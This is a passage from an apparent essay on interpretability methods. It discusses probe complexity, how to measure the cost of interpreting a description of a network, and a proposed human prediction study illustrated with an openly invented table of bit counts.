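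Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A complicated probe may learn to compute the property on its own, even if the network doesn't use it. Some researchers checked whether a probe could memorise random labels equally well, while others measured the probe's description length along with its errors. Sutter and colleagues report that researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy, and they find no principled way to do so for alignment maps either.

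### Can anyone measure the cost of interpretation?

Gauderis and colleagues call the interpretation cost subjective because it depends on a reader's goals, knowledge and ability to calculate. They give a formula for it but no procedure for finding its value. In the animal classifier, for instance, they argue that separating colour from animals doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, but they don't measure this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise list a clear definition of simplicity as an open problem. Counting the entities in an explanation doesn't adequately measure its simplicity, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a count treats complicated and simple entities alike.

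No single number can measure how clear a description is to every reader, as the philosophical defence of compression implies. But researchers can partly measure how clear it is to a particular group. They could give people a description of a network and a fixed amount of time, ask them to predict the network's answers, and calculate how many bits are needed to correct their predictions. They should also ask people to predict what happens when someone removes or changes part of the network, so that a description of the outputs alone isn't enough.

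The following invented results are for 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes:

| Description | Bits to write | Correct predictions | Bits to correct them | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | 100 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Brief label | 200 | 90% | 469 | 669 |
| Fuller explanation | 500 | 99% | 81 | 581 |

The fuller explanation is five times as long as the compressed weights, but it gives the shortest total because people can use it. The compressed weights would have a much smaller total if the decoder were a computer, which could decode them perfectly.

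This procedure isn't circular, because the predictions can be wrong, but its result depends on several choices. With only 300 questions, the brief label would have the shortest total, because the fuller explanation would have fewer errors to prevent. People who had studied similar networks might do as well with the label as with the fuller explanation. The time limit also matters, and the response-time experiments don't show how to convert seconds of reading into bits of description.

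The main practical obstacle is that training an SAE or a parameter decomposition involves many thousands of small adjustments, and nobody can run a study with people after each one. Researchers therefore need a measure that a computer can calculate, such as the number of active entries or needed components. They could check occasionally whether decompositions that score better on that measure also let people predict more about the network. Language models could replace human readers for more frequent checks, though it is still unclear how closely their scores match what people understand.
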